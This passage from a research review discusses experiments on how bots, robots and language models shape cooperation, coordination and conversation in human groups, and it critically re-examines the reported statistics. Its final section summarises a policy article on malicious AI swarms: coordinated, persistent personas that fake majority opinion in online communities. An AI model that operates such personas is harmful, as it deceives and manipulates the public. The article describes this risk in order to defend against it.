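The two main effects of the stingy bots only just reached significance, at P = 0.044 and P = 0.049 in one-sided tests, although Shirado and colleagues had registered both predictions in advance. The averages also leave out the person whose place the bot took. The other four people were more satisfied when the middle position held a bot that gave nothing than when it held a fifth person. A designer who could change the network might get the same result by removing the middle position.

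### Labeled bots and the exploitation of AI partners

In the public-goods sessions with labeled bots, players also knew which offers came from bots, and cooperation still rose. Shirado and Christakis tested labels only with the disengaged strategy.

Experiments with two players seem to point the other way. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and each pair played once. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 points while the partner got nothing. When the partner was human, 75% of second players chose the equal split, compared with 34% when it was an AI. People also cooperated less with an AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma (36% against 49%) and in Chicken (56% against 69%), a game in which both players do worst if both defect.

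People trusted the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, and took advantage of that. In a fourth game, where betraying a cooperative partner would have reduced their own earnings, the difference was small and not significant (80% against 86%).

The two sets of results are compatible because the designs differ. In the public-goods game, a player had to make the same choice toward everyone, so a player who exploited the bot also had to defect on about four people. The researchers measured cooperation in the whole group, and the bots worked by offering to change ties between people. Those changes are useful whether or not anyone feels obliged to the bot. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since Karpus and colleagues cite earlier repeated two-player games in which cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine.

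The stingy-bot game is a better test, because players could give different amounts to different neighbors. In a separate check with 128 people in 32 networks, Shirado and colleagues labeled the bots and found no significant change in group wealth or satisfaction. With reciprocal bots, for example, average wealth was 247.7 units with labels and 227.9 without. These are group averages from a small sample, and people may still have given less to labeled bots.

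The tendency to exploit AI also varies between countries. In 2025, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in two of the same games (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*). The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and felt much the same about exploiting either.

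### How many bots a group needs

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues published original research in the journal *PNAS* that found an intermediate share of bots best for cooperation. Their model and simulations involve no human participants.

In the model, simulated people cooperate or defect and tend to copy neighbors who earn more. They never copy the bots, which affect them only by changing what they earn. "Neutral" bots give everyone a payoff of zero, while bots resembling tit-for-tat treat cooperators better than defectors. Even neutral bots can help cooperation, because they take up places in the network and reduce contact between cooperators and defectors. If there are too many, though, they also keep cooperators from clustering and cut defectors off from cooperators they might copy.

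The model gives a minimum share of bots for cooperators to outnumber defectors in the long run. If cooperating costs *c*, gives a neighbor *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbors, the minimum for tit-for-tat bots is

p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1).

The figure for neutral bots is the tit-for-tat figure divided by c/b. In the 2020 game, c/b was 0.5 and people had about five neighbors including the bot, which gives 37.5% for tit-for-tat bots and 75% for neutral ones. Only about 18% of a typical player's neighbors were bots, so the model predicts that the tit-for-tat bots would not rescue cooperation, and they didn't. The comparison is rough because the model assumes that ties are fixed and that earnings affect behavior only slightly.

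Fu and colleagues also simulated bots run by language models, with policies such as always cooperating or being slow to punish, and again found a minimum and a best share of bots. The other players were also artificial, so the results suggest hypotheses for experiments but do not show that groups of people need that many bots.

### Bots that carry ideas across a network

Ueshima and colleagues connected people indirectly with bots that passed words between distant parts of a network. Groups of 15 searched 20,000 English nouns for a hidden target. The software ranked the nouns by how close they were to the target in word2vec, which represents words as points in a 300-dimensional space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In each of 25 rounds, players had seven seconds to enter a noun. They then saw its score, their neighbors' latest words and scores, and the best word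 that they or their neighbors had found. Everyone's bonus depended on the group's highest score.

Two bots each collected the latest words from their human neighbors, chose one without access to the target, and sent it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbors. The "most-similar" bot chose the word with the highest average similarity to the others, the "least-similar" bot chose the one with the lowest, and the "random" bot chose one at random. Given "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", the most-similar bot would send "cat" and the least-similar bot would send "desk".

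Each of the 125 groups in the main analysis played five games: one with each kind of bot, one without bots and one in which everybody worked alone. The researchers also varied the difficulty by creating five versions, each played by 25 groups. In four of the versions, they raised the scores of words around a decoy, which could be tall or short and wide or narrow. The wide decoys raised the scores of 12,000 nouns, which obscured the relation between a word's meaning and its score.

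Working in a network brought people's guesses 0.70 standard deviations closer to the target than working alone did. Adding bots had no overall effect. The most-similar bot did relatively better on easier problems. Its effect was 0.56 standard deviations larger with no decoy than with a short, wide decoy (95% interval 0.05 to 1.07), and 0.50 larger with a tall, narrow decoy than with the short, wide one (0.00 to 1.03). The bot's effect therefore depended on the problem, but even with no decoy, its groups were not statistically distinguishable from groups without bots.

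This probably works because, when people are already searching in roughly the right area, the word most like the others is often a good one, and passing it on spreads the group's shared judgment. But Ueshima and colleagues found a gain only in the average guess. They found no significant effect on the best word in each game, which the groups were trying to find and which determined their pay.

The bots brought extra ties with them, which confounds comparisons with bot-free games. The networks had an average of 21 ties between people, 20% of the 105 possible, and the bots added 11 ties to people, about half as many again. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by recruiting another 25 groups for the tall, wide decoy after an initial analysis, though they report the main results for the original 125 groups.

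### Creative groups with language models

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) adapted the word search for language models. Ten players took turns making ten guesses each, and every player received the best guess so far. In mixed groups, people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each took about half the turns. The best scores of these groups averaged 87.76, compared with 65.25 for groups of Gemini agents alone. Mixed groups also beat groups of only people. The agents took people's places in a chain, so extra ties cannot explain the result.

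The advantage of mixed groups was mainly speed, as human groups caught up by the ninth or tenth turn. People tried more different words in mixed groups but individually scored no better than in human groups, while the Gemini agents improved considerably. On their own, the agents searched close to the best guess in 99% of turns, even when that guess was poor. People helped them out of these dead ends, as the noisy bots had done for people in the color game. Making the model's output more random did not have the same effect.

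Results for mixed groups were less favorable in open-ended writing. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, repeatedly choose and rewrite short stories in a 25-position network. Human raters gave stories from AI-only networks an average of 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.48 for human-only networks and 2.33 for mixed ones. However, diversity increased most in the mixed networks, which ended with the most varied stories. People tended to keep characters and objects from the original story, such as John and his missing key, while GPT-4o introduced new material but its stories converged on similar cosmic themes.

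## Machines that change how people talk and take turns

The network experiments did not allow players to hold a conversation. In 2020, Traeger and colleagues tested whether a robot's remarks could change how people in the same room talk to one another.

### A robot that admits mistakes

In each group, three people and a NAO robot played 30 rounds of a game in which each player had to lay eight pieces of railroad track along the shortest route. If one player failed, the whole team failed the round. In some groups, a "vulnerable" robot admitted a mistake, told a story about itself or made a joke after each round. In others, a "neutral" robot stated a fact, such as the share of rounds the team had completed. In the rest, the robot stayed silent.

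People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 253.6 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124.2 seconds with the neutral robot and 119.9 with the silent one. The vulnerable condition differed significantly from the other two (P = 0.001 and P = 0.004), which did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the extra talk was between people. In total, people spoke to their human teammates for 178 minutes in the vulnerable condition and 83 minutes in each of the others. They spoke to the robot for 24 minutes in the vulnerable condition and 10 minutes in the neutral one.

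The robot's vulnerability did not affect how equally people shared the talking. The researchers measured how far each person's share of the group's talk was from one third, and scaled the result so that 0 meant exactly a third and 1 meant that one person did all the talking. Someone who did half the talking would score 0.25. The average was 0.25 with the silent robot and 0.14 with both talking robots, so regular remarks of either kind seem to have been enough to even out the conversation. But every group had a robot, so the experiment doesn't show how equally three people would have talked on their own. A silent humanoid robot at the table might itself make conversation awkward.

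The vulnerable remarks also mixed several elements. Traeger and colleagues showed pairs of remarks to 210 outside judges, who picked the intended one as more vulnerable by nearly three to one, but this does not separate the effect of admitting mistakes from that of telling jokes. The researchers recruited 195 people but lost 42 of them, more than a fifth, to recording failures and software faults. This could bias the results if these problems were more common in one condition.

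Groups could do little to raise their scores by talking more, because the two rigged failures per player largely fixed the score in advance. People with the vulnerable robot did describe their groups as more fun and more positive, but not as more supportive.

A supportive robot may make people less supportive. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020), two teenagers and a small tabletop robot worked on a survival puzzle for 15 minutes before a third teenager joined them. In 29 groups, the robot praised people by name for their ideas and said things like "yeah" while they talked. In ten groups, it only answered questions.

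Without the robot's support, teammates gave the newcomers 28.0 seconds of short spoken signals that they were listening, and gave the two insiders 14.9 seconds each. With the robot's support, the newcomers received only about 19.5 seconds, judging from the overall average, and the insiders' figure hardly changed. The researchers think the insiders felt less obliged to welcome the newcomer because the robot was already doing so.

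The evidence for this is thin. The key interaction has a P value of 0.045 and depends on ten groups without robot support. The direct comparison between newcomers with and without robot support was not significant, and people in supported groups felt no less included than people in unsupported ones. Newcomers did talk about 0.7 seconds more in the minute after the robot praised them than in the minute after it praised someone else, while insiders talked about 1.3 seconds less.

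### The game of chicken, with and without autosteering

The 2023 driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues gave a machine a larger part of what people normally do for each other. Two robot cars started at opposite ends of a one-lane road. In each of ten rounds, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and fell to zero over 30 seconds. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of their speed, and a driver who crashed earned nothing for that round.

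This is a game of chicken in which *b* is the most a driver can earn on a clear road, *c* is the cost of swerving by hand, and *c\** is the cost of an automatic swerve. The table uses illustrative values of *b* = $1.50, *c* = $0.60 and *c\** = $0.50.

| Your choice | You earn if the other goes straight | You earn if the other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Go straight, without autosteering | $0.00 | $1.50 |
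| Go straight, with autosteering | $1.00 | $1.50 |

Without autosteering, a driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. Two drivers who both swerve every time earn $0.90 a round. If they take turns giving way, each earns $1.50 in one round and $0.90 in the next, an average of $1.20.

Autosteering replaces the crash with two automatic swerves, so going straight earns $1.00 against a driver who goes straight, compared with $0.90 for swerving. Going straight also earns more against a driver who swerves, so it is the best choice in any single round whenever *c\** is less than *c*.

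Two drivers who both go straight each earn *b* − *c\**, or $1.00. If they take turns, each earns an average of *b* − *c*/2, or $1.20. Taking turns earns more only if *c\** exceeds *c*/2, which is $0.30. If an automatic swerve cost only $0.20, both drivers would each earn $1.30 by going straight and would have no financial reason to take turns.

Autosteering does not turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, although Shirado and colleagues say it does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but here two drivers who swerve earn $0.90 each and two who go straight earn $1.00. Changing the values would not help, because going straight is the best choice only when *c\** is no greater than *c*, and in that case mutual swerving cannot pay more. The dilemma appears only over several rounds. A driver who gives way loses $0.10 and lets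 the other earn an extra $0.50, so both gain if they take turns giving way.

### What the drivers did

The researchers tested four kinds of car. The first had autobraking, which stopped the car once when it came near an obstacle and left the drivers to work out who would go first. The second had autosteering, which swerved the car at the last moment. The third had both systems, and the fourth had only a warning. Half the pairs of drivers could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared only while the sender's car was in the other driver's view.

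| Assistance | Rounds of turn-taking, no messages | Rounds of turn-taking, with messages | How often players sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Autobraking alone raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6% (P = 0.013). It had no significant effect on turn-taking or crashes. Messages produced most of the turn-taking. But each condition had only 15 pairs playing ten rounds, so 24.7% is 37 rounds, which four pairs could have produced. The absence of turn-taking with autosteering is more convincing, because it held in all 30 pairs.

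With autosteering, when drivers couldn't send messages, exactly one driver gave way in only 4.7% of rounds. Drivers went faster and usually let the machine swerve. When they did send a message, the cars had often passed before the other driver could see it, and a message got through only 5.3% of the time.

Shirado and colleagues also scored each driver's behavior by how much it benefited the driver and the other person. The share of purely self-interested behavior rose from 13.6% with manual driving to 79.3% with autosteering. But the researchers gave drivers no credit for helping the other person when the car swerved automatically, on the grounds that the drivers did not intend to help. Drivers who relied on the system were therefore likely to be scored as self-interested, so the increase is weak evidence that people's attitudes changed.

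Autosteering also reduced collisions, which had occurred in 10.7% of manual rounds without messages (P = 0.005). Drivers reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average, which earned them an extra $0.125 a round. Although they stopped reciprocating, they earned more than even the manual drivers who successfully took turns. An automatic swerve seems to have cost less than half as much as a manual one once the time spent coordinating is included.

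Among pairs with messages, manual drivers earned $0.558 a round and autosteering drivers $0.654. The researchers describe the gap as a 14.7% "surcharge" that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate, but the cars were assigned at random, so nobody chose to pay it. The survey after the game provides better evidence that people valued reciprocity, because drivers were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of earnings.

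In another 30 pairs, the researchers switched autosteering on or off after the fifth round. When it came on, drivers quickly stopped giving way. When it went off, they did not give way significantly more often (P = 0.826), which the researchers interpret as a lasting effect of the technology. That conclusion depends on failing to detect a change in 15 pairs over five rounds. The result could also reflect a habit that a pair would soon drop, or that each driver would drop when paired with someone new.

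### Replacing a decision or changing the payoffs

Shirado and colleagues conclude that assistance harms reciprocity when it replaces human decisions and can help when it supports those decisions. A simpler explanation is that autosteering changed the payoffs and drivers responded sensibly.

The cars with both systems help separate these explanations. They stopped once, and if the driver kept going, they slowed by 75% and then swerved. This made an automatic swerve more expensive than a manual one. If an automatic swerve cost $0.70, for example, two drivers who went straight would earn $0.80 each, so swerving manually to earn $0.90 would again be the best response to someone going straight.

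Drivers without messages then gave way about as often as they did with autobraking alone. This supports the simpler explanation, because people stopped relying on the machine once it became expensive, even though it could still take over the steering. Turn-taking did not recover in the same way. With messages, it stayed at 5.3%, compared with 24.7% in manual driving, although it would have earned the drivers the most. The researchers suggest that people no longer saw a problem they had to solve together.

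But the payoffs still differed from those in manual driving. When two manual drivers both go straight, each loses the $0.90 they would have earned by swerving. In the example with both systems, the same mistake costs each driver $0.10. Drivers had much less to lose from failing to coordinate, which might be why they sent fewer messages. To test this, researchers could give manual drivers the same payoffs, for example by paying them $0.80 each instead of nothing when both go straight. If they took turns as often as other manual drivers, the loss of control would be the better explanation.

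Whether a machine supports or replaces people also depends on which decision it takes over. Autobraking takes over the decision to brake but gives drivers more time to settle who goes first. Autosteering removes the need for drivers to settle that.

### Real and virtual cars

In a 2025 study, Shirado and colleagues compared robot cars with virtual ones. All 240 players knew whether their cars were physical or virtual. The table shows the results without autosteering.

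| Cars and messages | Collisions | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Real, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Real, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

Real cars crashed less often, but they increased turn-taking only when people could send messages. With autosteering, nobody took turns in any of the four combinations. In a model of total earnings over ten rounds, pairs with virtual manual cars and no messages earned $5.12 per person. Real cars added $1.03 and autosteering added $1.23.

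Players' comments fit the idea that autosteering removed the shared problem. One player "wasn't really concerned about the other driver" and trusted the system to move them out of the way. A player who steered manually reported taking turns so that both could earn more.

The new evidence comes mainly from the virtual cars. The results for real cars almost match those from 2023, including the same 24.7%, and the two papers may share some data. The analysis of turn-taking treats 1,200 rounds as independent observations although each pair played ten of them, so its P values make the effects of realism look more certain than they are. The finding that pairs with autosteering never took turns does not depend on that analysis.

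### Programming a machine in advance

Handing a decision to a machine can make people less selfish. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch with 1,225 volunteers. People cooperated more when programming autonomous vehicles than when driving themselves.

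Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma with three other people. Over ten rounds, they chose whether to turn on the air conditioning after their car stopped. Half decided on the spot and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed it were more likely to cooperate by turning the air conditioning off.

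The team had expected the opposite. They think planning ahead makes the immediate reward less prominent, so people give more thought to the group. They found the same effect in an abstract version of the game without vehicles.

In a 2022 experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their moves to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

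These results are compatible with the driving experiments, because people who program a vehicle in advance still decide how it should treat others, while the drivers with autosteering never had to. People who program an air conditioner don't exchange favors during the game, so that experiment can't show whether people who delegate still learn to take turns. In the dice experiments that Christakis cites in *The Economist*, delegation made people less honest, so its effect probably depends on what they have to specify.

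### Language models that suggest what to say

Shirado's group has also studied AI that writes for people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 people discussed divisive political topics in 60 sessions, 20 in each of three conditions. In each of four rounds, they talked in small groups for three minutes and could then change groups.

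People in one condition had no assistance. In the others, GPT-4o suggested messages that people could send with one click. "Individual" assistance helped each person argue their own position. "Relational" assistance also took account of the other group members' views and looked for common ground.

The model wrote 45.1% of messages under individual assistance and 37.0% under relational assistance. When people used a suggestion, they sent it unedited 96.3% of the time. They sent more messages in total but wrote about 24% fewer themselves.

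The main outcome was how strongly people sorted themselves into groups with similar opinions, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. This sorting fell by 0.135 under relational assistance, a significant difference from sessions without assistance (P = 0.004). People rarely changed their opinions, and the groups became more mixed because people moved between them. They switched groups about equally often in all three conditions but chose different groups to join.

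Individual assistance did not significantly change sorting on the same measure (P = 0.608), but it did increase the difference between groups' average opinions. The model giving this assistance was instructed to reinforce people's views, even if that was divisive, and not to seek compromise. A more neutral writing assistant might not widen that difference.

Huq and colleagues also found the kind of spillover the lab looks for. Under relational assistance, even the messages people wrote themselves were more positive than those in unassisted sessions (P = 0.006). People were reading both the model's suggestions and others' friendlier messages, so the experiment cannot separate the two influences. It also cannot show whether the politeness hid disagreements that would matter over a longer period.

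The experiment suggests that replacing human effort does not always harm relations between people. Relational assistance supplied more than a third of the messages and still led to more mixed groups. Autosteering reacted only to the distance between cars, while the relational prompt directed the machine to take the other people's views into account.

### Deliberate harm from AI swarms

The harms in the driving experiments are side effects of a safety system. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article that Christakis co-wrote with Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and others in *Science* in January 2026, is about machines deployed deliberately to manipulate people. It argues that language models and autonomous agents could let a few operators run large numbers of convincing online personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to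 how people respond. By joining real communities and repeating a message in many different voices, these personas could create a false impression that most people agree with it.

The article recommends better detection of coordinated accounts, ways to verify that an account belongs to a real person, and independent monitoring of influence campaigns. It is an argument about a risk and does not report an experiment from the Yale program. The lab's finding that a few hidden bots can affect a small network makes the concern more plausible, but those bots followed simple rules in short games and were not designed to change political beliefs.
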